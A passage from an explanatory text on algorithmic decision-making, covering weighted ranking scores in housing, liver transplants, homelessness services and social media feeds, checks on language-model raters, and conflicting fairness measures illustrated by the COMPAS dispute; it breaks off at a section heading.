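A change in the action is a reason to revise the record, even if the model stays the same. If a quick blood test replaced the scan and made a false alarm a third as bad, a miss would be 27 times as bad as a false alarm, and the cut-off would fall to 3.6%. All of the original 1,000 patients are above that cut-off, so the clinic could test them all and stop using the model.

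## Combining several goals in one ranking score

The clinic's cut-off weighed two kinds of mistake about a single outcome. Many institutions have several goals at once, such as helping the people in most danger and being fair to those who have waited longest. A common way to combine them is a *composite score*, which multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results:

score = (weight 1 × measure 1) + (weight 2 × measure 2) + …

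Suppose the invented city has one subsidised flat and three applicants. A will move into a care home next year, so the flat would help A mostly in the short term. C can stay with friends for much of this year but has nowhere to go after that.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Months of homelessness prevented, next year** | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| **Months of homelessness prevented, next five years** | 12 | 20 | 30 |
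| **Years on the waiting list** | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The city first gives a weight of 0.7 to months prevented in the next year and 0.3 to years waited. It then tries three changes, one at a time:

| Version of the score | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 7.3 | 5.8 | 4.6 | A, B, C |
| **Weights swapped** | 3.7 | 4.2 | 5.4 | C, B, A |
| **Waiting time in months instead of years** | 10.6 | 15.7 | 24.4 | C, B, A |
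| **Five-year horizon instead of one year** | 8.7 | 14.9 | 22.8 | C, B, A |

Each change reverses the order. The first openly changes the priorities, but the other two could look like technical details. Counting the wait in months instead of years multiplies its influence by 12, although the stated weights remain 0.7 and 0.3.

The city could avoid the problem with units by rescaling each measure so that the lowest applicant gets 0 and the highest gets 1, but each applicant's score would then depend on who else applies. With weights of 0.4 for prevention over the next year and 0.6 for waiting, A would score 0.4 and C 0.6. If someone who had waited 16 years then applied, C's rescaled wait would drop from 1 to 0.33 and C's score would drop to 0.2. C would now rank below A, although nothing about either applicant had changed. The city could prevent this by fixing the ranges in advance.

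B is second on both measures, and no choice of weights in a weighted sum puts B first. Other all-round candidates can miss first place in the same way. To favour such candidates, the city could rank people by the lower of their two rescaled measures, which would put B first.

### Livers: counting five years or a lifetime

The United Kingdom doesn't have enough donated livers for everyone who needs one. British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three goals that the health service considered for sharing them out. Ranking by *need* puts the sickest patients first, ranking by *utility* puts first those who would live longest after a transplant, and ranking by *benefit* puts first those who would gain the most life from it. Since 2018 the national scheme has used benefit for most adults who are offered a liver from a donor who died of brain injury:

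transplant benefit score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). A working group set up in 2013 was asked to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival after joining the list. A year later, it recommended a system based on benefit.

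Both halves of the formula are in days, but they don't affect the ranking equally. In practice, the score mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die without a transplant, which is close to ranking by need. This happens because the score includes only the first five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain that about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the first half of the formula, survival with a transplant, is about 4.5 years for most groups and varies too little to change the ranking much.

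Researchers modelled the effect on different age groups by combining the records of patients assessed in Edinburgh with synthetic data. The younger and older patients had the same median score on a standard measure of disease severity. The other medians were:

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted survival with a transplant** | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| **Predicted survival without one** | 861 days | 263 days |
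| **Transplant benefit score** | 706 | 1,317 |

A longer horizon could reverse this order. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 30 more years with a transplant and 2.4 without one, while a 65-year-old would live 12 more years with a transplant and 0.7 without one. The younger patient would gain 27.6 years and the older one 11.3.

The developers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. A patient group had objected in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the cap would underestimate how much younger people would benefit. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* later reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

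Some criticism of the score was exaggerated. One liver specialist told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could never score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and 285 more through other routes.

The scheme also had early success by its own standards. Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after joining the list improved. Some of them had helped to develop the scheme, and they compared results from before and after it began. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that some of the gain came from replacing regional lists with a national one. Later results are less clear.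 NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 6% to 12% since.

Cancer patients were disadvantaged for a different reason. The developers had used different data to build separate survival models for patients with and without cancer. Together, these models implied that a patient would live longer on the waiting list with cancer than without it. For most of the first three years, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022 but kept the five-year limit.

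A goal that the score leaves out has a weight of zero. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), patient groups asked for quality of life to count and quoted a patient who had spent over three years on the list and become too ill to work. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to a draft of the official review that September, describes recommendations to base the score on need, include quality of life and stop using age as an unadjusted variable. The draft also proposed an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. By December 2025 the review was complete and about to be implemented, according to Manas's *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025).

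Scoring by need would not necessarily help younger patients. If older patients do die sooner without a transplant, an accurate measure of urgency will still rank them higher. Counting a transplant's benefit over a patient's whole lifetime would direct more livers to younger patients, but would probably lead to more deaths on the waiting list. Better data could make either score more accurate, but people would still have to choose which one to use.

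An institution can also divide places between goals instead of adding the goals together. Some patients need a new liver because of symptoms that survival predictions don't capture well. The UK scheme randomly assigns 10% of the livers that reach this stage to these patients' list, and offers those livers by waiting time. Another option is a strict order of priority. UK children waiting for a heart came behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older. Doctors and families objected that children waited five times as long, and on 2 December 2026 the transplant service announced that children would get much higher priority from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

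### Homelessness: adding up signs of vulnerability

Since 2012, the US housing department has required communities that receive its homelessness funding to assess people in a standard way and house the most vulnerable first, as USC's *CESTTRR Final Report 2023* (2023) explains. Many chose the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire developed by the consultancy OrgCode. It gives points for answers on topics such as a person's history of homelessness, income and use of emergency services, and a higher total means a higher priority for housing. Local agencies that adopted the questionnaire therefore also adopted the weights OrgCode had set.

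In 2019 the research group C4 Innovations found that white people had higher average scores than people of colour, according to King County's *How we use data to combat racial disparities in homeless housing* (2019). Hennepin County's *Dropping racially biased tool create more equitable access to services* reports that the same pattern in Minnesota led to more housing referrals for white people. In Los Angeles, The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) found lower priority scores for Black and Latino people. Black people made up about 9% of Los Angeles County's population in 2022 but 30% of those experiencing homelessness.

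A gap in average scores does not prove that the questionnaire treats equally vulnerable people differently, because the groups could differ in vulnerability, especially if discrimination pushes people of colour with fewer health problems into homelessness. But there are good reasons to doubt how the questionnaire assigns points. According to Hennepin County, communities across the country have questioned the tool's validity, saying that it was not culturally appropriate and did not account for trauma. Suppose two men each have eight problems worth one point apiece. One mentions all eight, while the other distrusts the interviewer and mentions five. The first gets priority, although their needs are equal. Points for using emergency services can also disadvantage people who avoid hospitals, much as predicted costs did in the care programme.

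New weights alone would not solve this. If the second man leaves out problems of every kind, he will score lower however the city weights them. The agency would have to change how it asks the questions, or check the answers against other records. It could then compare later outcomes, such as serious illness or death, among people with similar scores.

OrgCode announced in December 2020 that it would phase out the tool and said that something better should replace it. Hennepin County stopped using the tool. The Los Angeles homelessness agency acknowledged "troubling racial disparities" and told The Markup that it was developing a new tool with two universities. The agency's spokesperson added that the city also needed a new approach to administering housing.

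### Social media: what people react to and what they want

A social media feed scores posts in the same way. The platform predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, and adds up the predictions, giving each a weight. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. For an insulting political post, the chances are 5% and 8%. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, the photo ranks higher, with a score of 0.31 against 0.13. If a reply, angry or friendly, has a weight of 10, the insulting post ranks higher, with a score of 0.85 against 0.40.

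In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. The company's own randomised experiments had shown that people spent more time on Twitter with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this feed also gave people what they wanted.

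The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, usually with the two sets mixed together. Each person rated both sets, so differences between users could not explain the results.

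The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 *standard deviations* (a measure of how much results typically vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the user's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, users felt worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected.

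The researchers also built a third feed from the collected tweets that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but may have shown people more posts that agreed with their existing views. A platform that also wants users to encounter opposing opinions would therefore have to weight that goal separately from users' stated preferences.

This is good evidence that Twitter's objective changed what people would see, beyond the effect of their choice of whom to follow. The evidence about lasting effects is weaker, because participants rated about twenty tweets at a time and the third feed was an exploratory simulation. Users who disliked the ranking could already switch to the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues recommend combining engagement with stated preferences. An earlier method that Milli helped develop uses passive engagement only to the extent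 that it predicts what users say they value.

### When a language model gives the score

Instead of using a formula, an institution can now ask a language model to rate an application or a document. The instructions, or *prompt*, then state the objective. Suppose the city gives the model each application for the flat with the request "Rate this person's need for housing from 0 to 100." The request doesn't specify how much waiting time matters, or whether need means need this year or over the next five years. The model's rating will reflect some answer to both questions, but no official has chosen those answers, and they may differ from one application to the next.

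A more detailed rubric leaves less for the model to decide. The city could ask the model only for facts, such as how long the applicant has waited and where they can sleep next month, and then calculate the score with ordinary software. Officials could see each weight and change it without rewriting the prompt. The admissions rubric described earlier similarly separated facts from weights.

The wording of each criterion still matters. "Communicates well" could mean that an applicant gives clear information or writes polished English, and the second meaning would count against many recent immigrants. Rewording a question changed the answers of the human labellers described earlier. Designers likewise shouldn't assume that two versions of a prompt are equivalent just because they seem to mean the same thing.

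The scoring scale can also change the order. Suppose a model rates two job applicants from 0 to 100 on experience and writing. The first gets 79 and 79, and the second gets 81 and 61, so the first wins by 158 to 142. On a five-point scale where each point covers 20 marks, the first gets 4 and 4, while the second gets 5 and 4 and wins by 9 to 8. The coarser scale counts a two-mark lead in experience as a full point and an 18-mark gap in writing as a tie.

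Milli and colleagues also asked GPT-4, a language model, their questions about tweets, and its answers led to the same broad conclusions as the users' answers. This result supports using a model to compare large sets of texts, where mistakes about individual items can cancel out. It is much weaker support for scoring people, since an applicant receives one score and gains nothing if the model makes the opposite mistake about someone else. The researchers also note that the model saw only the text of each tweet, without images or linked pages, and that such models have their own biases.

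Before using a model to score people, the city could run these checks on a few hundred old applications:

- **Repetition:** Submit the same application several times with the same prompt, to learn how much the score varies by chance.
- **Wording:** Have two or three officials write the criteria independently, and compare who would be selected under each version.
- **Order:** If the model compares applicants with each other, show every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.
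- **Format:** Compare separate ratings with direct comparisons, and a fine scale with a coarse one.
- **Group cues:** Change only the name or other signs of group membership, and repeat this for each wording and format.

Suppose the model compares 100 pairs of applicants, seeing each pair in both orders. It picks the same person both times for 80 pairs, whoever comes first for 15, and whoever comes second for 5. The order of the files would decide the result for those last 20 pairs. If caseworkers always list applicants by application date or surname, the same kinds of people could benefit each time. Averaging the two orders would remove this advantage, but the 20 pairs would end in ties that the city must break another way.

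### Testing whether the weights can be defended

The same approach works for any composite score, whether the measures come from a questionnaire, a statistical model or a language model:

1. Write down each measure with its weight, unit, range and time horizon, and list the goals that the score leaves out.
2. Ask officials and the people affected what range of weights they could accept. Error costs can help here if the measures are predictions.
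3. Change one weight at a time across that range, keeping the others in the same proportion to each other.
4. Do the same for the units, the ranges and the time horizon, and try leaving out each measure in turn.
5. List everyone who gains or loses a place, count them by group, and read their files.
6. For each change, write down the reason the institution would give to someone who lost a place because of it.

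A comes first for the single flat if prevention over the next year has a weight above about 0.45, and C comes first below that. If everyone consulted wants a weight between 0.6 and 0.8, they don't need to agree on the exact figure, because A gets the flat at any weight in that range. The horizon still needs discussion, since a five-year horizon would give the flat to C at any of those weights.

With more places, the list of changes is longer but often still manageable. Suppose the city has 50 flats and 200 applicants, and reducing the weight on prevention from 0.7 to 0.5 replaces six of the 50 successful applicants. The six who gain a flat have waited nine years on average. Of the six who lose one, five arrived in the country recently and could not have joined the list earlier. Officials may still believe that long waits deserve more weight, but they would now have to defend that choice to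 the five newcomers. They could also count the wait from the date a person became homeless and check who changes places.

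## Choosing a fairness measure when the measures conflict

Once the city has settled its label, cut-off and weights, its officials will want to know whether the system treats different groups fairly. Researchers have proposed many formal measures of fairness, and the same system can be fair by one and unfair by another. Officials therefore have to choose a measure, preferably before they see the results.

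### Five measures and how to meet them badly

*Equal selection rates*, also called demographic or statistical parity, means selecting the same share of each group. This protects a group's access to jobs or places regardless of its members' records. An employer that distrusts its own performance records might choose this measure. But the employer could satisfy it by interviewing men carefully and picking the same share of women at random. The women hired would then perform worse on average, which could seem to confirm a prejudice against them.

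*Equal error rates*, or equalised odds, means that groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Blameless people in a group that is often wrongly flagged have an obvious reason to want this. But an agency can lower a group's false positive rate by predicting less accurately for that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel simulated this with data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, by giving low-risk and high-risk Black defendants the same average score. The false positive rate for Black defendants fell to the White level only when their scores were barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.57. At that point, the people detained were no longer the riskiest.

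*Equal true positive rates*, often called equality of opportunity, means selecting the same share of people who have the outcome in each group. It suits decisions where selection benefits those people, such as sick patients or qualified applicants. It does not limit false positives, so a clinic could meet it by scanning nearly everyone in the group whose disease it predicts worst.

*Calibration within groups* gives a score the same meaning in each group, which matters most to the judge or caseworker who acts on it. COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, was not calibrated across men and women in Broward County. Women with a score of seven were rearrested less than 50% of the time, and men with the same score more than 60%.

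A lender can discriminate even with calibrated scores by ignoring information about individual applicants. Suppose 100 people in a mostly Black district apply for loans. Eighty have a 5% risk of default and 20 have a 55% risk, so the average is 15%. A bank that looks only at the district gives everyone a score of 15%, which is calibrated. If the bank rejects anyone with a score above 10%, it refuses all 100. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

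*Similar treatment of similar individuals*, or individual fairness, is the horizontal equity mentioned earlier. It protects people from arbitrary differences in treatment, and would matter to an applicant whose neighbour got a better result in the same circumstances. But someone has to define "similar", and an employer could define it by which university people attended. A yes-or-no decision also can't fully satisfy this measure, as *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) proves. With a cut-off of 0.15, the city investigates an applicant who scores 0.151 but not one who scores 0.149. It could reduce this difference in treatment by making the chance of an investigation rise gradually with the score.

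### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a system flags people in two groups of 1,000. The base rate is 50% in Group 1 and 20% in Group 2. In both groups, 60% of flags are right and the system finds 60% of the people with the outcome. Everything else follows:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **People with the outcome** | 500 | 200 |
| **Correct flags (60% of those people)** | 300 | 120 |
| **All flags (60% of them correct)** | 500 | 200 |
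| **Mistaken flags** | 200 | 80 |
| **People without the outcome** | 500 | 800 |
| **False positive rate** | 40% | 10% |

A blameless person in Group 1 is four times as likely to be flagged, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − share of flags that are right) ÷ share of flags that are right] × true positive rate

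The false positive rate is 1 × ⅔ × 0.6 = 0.4 for Group 1 and ¼ × ⅔ × 0.6 = 0.1 for Group 2. If the groups have different base rates but the same precision and true positive rate, their false positive rates can be equal only if every flag is right or the system finds nobody with the outcome.

An agency that wants equal false positive rates has to let another measure differ between the groups. It could cut Group 1's false positive rate to 10% and keep 60% of that group's flags right, but it would then make only 75 correct flags and find 15% of the group's cases. Or it could let the share of flags that are right differ. If the model is accurate enough, the agency could find 60% of cases and mistakenly flag 20% of blameless people in both groups, with 75% of flags right in Group 1 and 43% in Group 2. Chouldechova thinks this second option may be better in some cases.

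Selection rates would still differ, because at those error rates the system would flag 400 people in Group 1 and 280 in Group 2. When base rates differ, a system can have equal error rates and equal selection rates across groups only if it flags people with and without the outcome at the same rate, as a lottery would.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions:

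- Scores are calibrated within each group, in the strict sense that a score equals the actual rate.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The proof is short. Call the average score *y* for people with the outcome and *x* for people without it. If scores are calibrated, a group's scores add up to the number of its members who have the outcome. For the two groups above:

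500*x* + 500*y* = 500, so *x* + *y* = 1

800*x* + 200*y* = 200, so 4*x* + *y* = 1

When the base rates differ, the only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means every prediction is perfect. The other exception is equal base rates, because the two equations are then the same and have many solutions. For example, giving everyone the base rate as a score would meet all three conditions, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whom to select.

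Equal base rates allow the measures to agree but do not guarantee it. The clinic's northern and southern patients had the disease equally often, yet a single cut-off gave them false positive rates of 17% and 40%. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. This result applies to human judgement as well as computer models.

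### The dispute over COMPAS

Both results came out of an argument about COMPAS. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, denied this.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica obtained the scores that Broward County gave to people awaiting trial in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later arrest records. It counted a score of 5 or more, which the company labels medium or high risk, as a flag. These figures come from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

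| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Number** | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| **Arrested again within two years** | 51% | 39% |
| **Flagged** | 59% | 35% |
| **False positive rate** | 45% | 23% |
| **False negative rate** | 28% | 48% |
| **Share of flags that were right** | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe emphasised that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, and in its *Response to ProPublica* it "unequivocally" rejected the charge of racial bias.

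The criminal justice researchers Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel sided with the company on this point in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They compared the rearrest rates of White and Black defendants within each risk band and found rates of 29% and 35% at low risk, 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk, respectively. They argued that the testing profession checks for bias this way, and that a difference in average scores is not bias in itself.

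They also objected that ProPublica had combined the medium-risk and high-risk groups, and that Northpointe had designed these scores for people on probation, not for people awaiting trial. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica answered that counting only the high-risk group made the disparity worse, with Black defendants who were not arrested again three times as likely as White ones to be flagged. It also pointed out that Broward County mainly used the scores before trial.

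ProPublica's two-year datasets had a flaw that neither side noticed at the time. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept some people who were arrested again even though it had not followed them for a full two years. This makes the rearrest rates in the table too high and makes a flag look more reliable than it was. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

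Both sides had calculated correctly from the data they had, but the theorems showed that no imperfect tool could have satisfied both fairness measures when rearrest rates differed so much between the groups. Chouldechova calculated that, with 59% of flags correct in both groups, lowering the Black false positive rate to the White one would have required COMPAS to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were arrested again, instead of 28%.

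But the theorems did not make a gap this large inevitable. If, in both groups, 60% of flags had been right and COMPAS had flagged 60% of the people who were later arrested, the false positive rates would have been 42% and 26%, a gap of 16 points instead of the actual 21. A more accurate tool could have narrowed the gap further.

The choice between the measures was also not a mathematical question. If a flag added six months to a sentence, then with ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who would not be arrested again would serve 1.3 months more on average than White defendants who would not be. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* quotes Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who helped to develop the equal error rates measure, as objecting that one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the predictions. It also reports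 that Chouldechova had reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often for both groups. The share of flags that were right then rose to 69% for Black defendants and stayed at 59% for White defendants. A court using this version would require stronger evidence to flag a Black defendant, and would face the legal objections to race-specific cut-offs.

The controversy had little practical effect at first. Wisconsin's Supreme Court cited it but upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing, as The Washington Post (2016) reported. Late that year, Broward County officials said they had not changed how they used the scores.

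### When the label is wrong

ProPublica and Northpointe both treated a new arrest as if it were a new crime. Error rates, true positive rates and calibration all compare predictions with a label such as arrest, so a system can pass these tests and still treat groups very differently.

Suppose the invented city has 1,000 applicants in the north and 1,000 in the south, with 100 cases of fraud in each. In the south, investigators have also recorded 100 honest mistakes as overpayments. The system flags these people:

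| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| **People who committed fraud** | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| **Honest people recorded as overpaid** | none recorded | 60 of 100 |
| **Everyone else** | 45 of 900 | 40 of 800 |
| **False positive rate, judged by the label** | 5% | 5% |
| **False positive rate, judged by fraud** | 5% | 11% |

The system also finds 60% of recorded overpayments in both places, so an auditor who uses the label would report equal error rates. Yet honest southerners are more than twice as likely to be investigated. Selection rates don't depend on the label, so comparing them would reveal a difference, 10.5% against 16%, but not whether it was justified.

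Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021) distinguish statistical bias, where data misrepresent the world as it is, from societal bias, where accurate data record an unjust world. Better measurement can fix only statistical bias, so even accurate labels can be open to objection. For example, a lender's records of women's wages may be correct and still reflect years of unequal pay.

### How beliefs about the data lead to different measures

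Friedler and colleagues argue that much disagreement about fairness measures is really about how the data came to look as they do. They describe two opposing assumptions, which they call *worldviews*, and illustrate them with college admissions.

Under the "what you see is what you get" assumption, grades and test scores closely reflect applicants' real ability, so a college that treats applicants with similar records similarly also treats applicants of similar ability similarly. Under the "we're all equal" assumption, ability has almost the same distribution in every group, so a gap in test scores must come from the tests or the records. The college should then aim for similar admissions outcomes across groups.

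People can also hold the second view as a moral principle. They may accept that applicants from bad schools are less prepared, but think a college should not penalize them for this because they did not choose their schools. No data could refute this position, because it depends on when in a person's life one thinks opportunities should be equal.

Either worldview does harm if it is wrong. A college that trusts distorted records repeats the distortion. If the groups differ in what the college wants to measure, requiring equal results means rejecting applicants from one group in favour of less able applicants from another.

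Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, connect these beliefs to particular measures. Their test is whether the gap between groups' selection rates is larger than the real gap in the construct. If everyone is equal, the real gap is zero, so selection rates should be equal. If the label is accurate, equal error rates are enough to pass the test, because:

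gap in selection rates = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in base rates

In the earlier example with error rates of 20% and 40%, the system flagged 40% of Group 1 and 28% of Group 2. That 12-point gap is well below the 30-point gap in base rates. Making flags equally reliable in both groups does not limit the gap in this way. An agency could flag 800 people in Group 1, 480 of them correctly, and five in Group 2, three correctly. In both groups 60% of flags would be right, but selection rates would differ by almost 80 points.

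People who agree on a worldview can still disagree about which fairness measure fits it. Yeom and Tschantz note that Reuben Binns matched "what you see is what you get" with calibration instead, because a calibrated score should prevent a less qualified applicant from getting a better result than a more qualified one.

They also think that neither extreme is likely to be true, and propose intermediate worldviews with a parameter for how biased the data are. These fit the evidence in earlier sections better. If a check of old files showed that only 10 points of the 30-point gap between the groups were real, the 12-point gap in selection rates would be slightly too large by their test.

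A designer can often investigate which worldview fits the data instead of picking one on principle. The answer may also change with the label, since arrest records can be distorted in opposite directions for drug offences and violence. Ready-made methods can hide the choice, because anyone who uses one also adopts its assumption. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) sorts ranking methods by whether they aim for equal outcomes or equal treatment.

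### When error rates differ because risks are spread differently

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to equal error rates on more basic grounds. A false positive rate averages over everyone without the predicted outcome, including people whose risk is far above or below the cut-off. They argue that unfair treatment happens at the cut-off, when a decision maker applies a stricter standard to one group. Groups whose risks are spread differently can face the same standard and still have different error rates, as the clinic's patients did. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*.

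Corbett-Davies and Goel's model of violent rearrest in Broward County had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for White defendants. Worse predictions for Black defendants do not explain the gap, because the model ranked risk slightly more accurately among them (AUC 0.76) than among White defendants (0.75).

A group's false positive rate can also fall when the group's situation gets worse. Suppose a court detains 450 of 1,000 Black defendants who would not have committed a violent crime, a rate of 45%. Police then start arresting more Black people for minor drug offences. This adds 500 low-risk defendants, none of whom would have committed a violent crime, and the court releases them all. The false positive rate falls to 30%, although nobody is better off and 500 more people have been arrested. Mitchell and colleagues make the related point that a measure covering only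 people who were arrested can miss unfairness in who gets arrested.

Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everyone. In the 2023 version of their paper, they and three other researchers add that formal fairness constraints typically lead to policies that do worse on every goal than another possible policy would.

One reply is that a gap can be harmful even if nobody applied a double standard. Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend were mistakenly flagged more often than their white counterparts, whatever the shape of the risk distribution. Chouldechova found that the gap persisted among people with few earlier arrests and minor charges. After she adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and type of charge, the odds of a mistaken flag were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants. Longer criminal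 records therefore do not explain the whole gap, but this doesn't refute the objection, since risks could still be spread differently among people who match on those factors.

Designers also have some control over how risk is distributed. Corbett-Davies and Goel think policy goals and available data usually leave them little choice. But using illness instead of medical costs as the prediction target greatly changed the estimated needs of Black patients, and better features can separate people whom a model had grouped together. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers have less infra-marginality. An institution that explains away a gap in error rates too quickly may never look for information its model lacks.

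A single cut-off is also only as fair as the scores it is applied to. The bank that scored whole districts was unfair even though it applied the same cut-off to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this, so they insist that scores use all the relevant information.

Their objection is a good reason not to treat an error gap as proof of discrimination, but a much weaker reason not to measure error rates at all. Yeom and Tschantz treat fairness measures as diagnostic tests and a failed test as the start of an investigation, which seems right for error rates.

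### Matching the measure to the decision

These steps put the questions in an order that a designer can follow:

1. Decide whether a flag brings a burden or a benefit. With a burden, start with the false positive rate, because the people most at risk are those flagged by mistake. With a benefit, start with the true positive rate, because they are the people the system misses.
2. Check the label separately in each group, using a sample of reopened cases or a better measurement.
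3. If the label is sound, use all relevant information, check calibration in each group and set the cut-off from the costs of mistakes. Then compare error rates and look for the cause of any gap.
4. If the label is distorted, correct it or choose another before adjusting anything else. Where that is impossible, recalculate the measures under several plausible assumptions about the distortion.
5. If the label can't be repaired, or the institution wants to offset an earlier disadvantage, consider equal selection rates or a limit on the gap. State the reason publicly, and check that the selection is equally careful in each group.
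6. Compare pairs of similar people who received different decisions, and ask whether the institution could explain the difference to them.
7. Record which measure the system fails, who bears the consequences and why officials accept them.

Applied to four decisions from earlier sections, the steps might lead to these starting points:

| Decision | Mistake to worry about most | Trust in the label | Where to start |
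|---|---|---|---|
| **Diabetes screening** | A missed illness | High, because it includes laboratory tests | Calibration in each group, then true positive rates |
| **Detention before trial** | Detaining someone who would have committed no crime | Limited, and different for each offence | False positive rates under several assumptions about unrecorded crime |
| **Hiring based on past managers' decisions** | Rejecting a capable applicant | Low | A better label, with selection rates as a check until there is one |
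| **Benefit investigations** | Investigating an honest applicant | Unknown until someone reopens old files | False positive rates in the reopened files |

In the city's case, the reopened files would show false positive rates of 5% in the north and 11% in the south. Officials could equalize the rates by raising the southern cut-off, but the system would then miss more southern fraud and still confuse fraud with honest mistakes. They would do better to retrain the model on the corrected files and then compare the rates again.

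## Measuring what fairness costs and when it costs nothing

In the invented city, raising the southern cut-off would make the system fairer but cause it to miss more fraud, while retraining on corrected files might make it fairer without missing more. Researchers disagree about how much performance a system loses when it is made fairer, partly because they use different methods to make it fairer and partly because they hold different things fixed when they measure the loss.

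### Constraints, weights and changed targets

Suppose a job-training programme has 100 places and measures benefit in thousands of dollars of extra yearly earnings. Group A has 100 candidates with a benefit of 10 each. Group B has 50 candidates whose benefit, according to the programme's records, is 9 each. An efficiency-oriented design gives every place to group A, for a total benefit of 1,000.

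A designer who wants a fairer result can add a *constraint* on the gap between the groups:

maximise total benefit, subject to: gap between groups ≤ δ

Here δ (delta) is the largest gap the designer will accept. If the gap is the difference between the groups' numbers of places and δ is zero, each group gets 50 places and the total is 500 + 450 = 950, so fairness appears to reduce the total by 5%. Equal selection rates would reduce it less. Group A has twice as many candidates as group B, so it would get about 67 places and group B 33, for a total of 967.

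Another option is to put a *weight* on some people's gains:

maximise (benefit to A) + *w* × (benefit to B)

With a weight of 1.1, a place for someone in group B counts as 9.9, and group A still gets every place. With a weight of 1.2, it counts as 10.8, and all 50 candidates in group B get in. The change is this sudden only because everyone within a group has the same benefit. Officials who use a weight decide how much extra a gain to group B is worth and then see what gap remains, while those who use a constraint decide on the gap and then see how much total benefit is lost.

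The designer can also change the target. Suppose a follow-up survey shows that the course actually raises group B's earnings by 11, not 9:

| Places for A and B | Total by the records (B gains 9) | True total (B gains 11) |
|---|---|---|
| **100 and 0** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **75 and 25** | 975 | 1,025 |
| **50 and 50** | 950 | 1,050 |

The equal split is now the most efficient choice, and the apparent loss of efficiency came entirely from the label. With the right label, the programme needs no constraint or weight, because maximising the total already gives group B all 50 places. Changing the label from medical costs to illness had a similar effect in the hospital programme.

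*The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) concludes from cases like this that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because accuracy is always measured against the outcome someone chose to predict. That is a good reason to distrust any single figure for the cost of fairness, but it doesn't make the cost zero. If the survey had put group B's true benefit at 7, the equal split would have cost 150, three times as much as the records suggested.

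### The fairness-accuracy frontier

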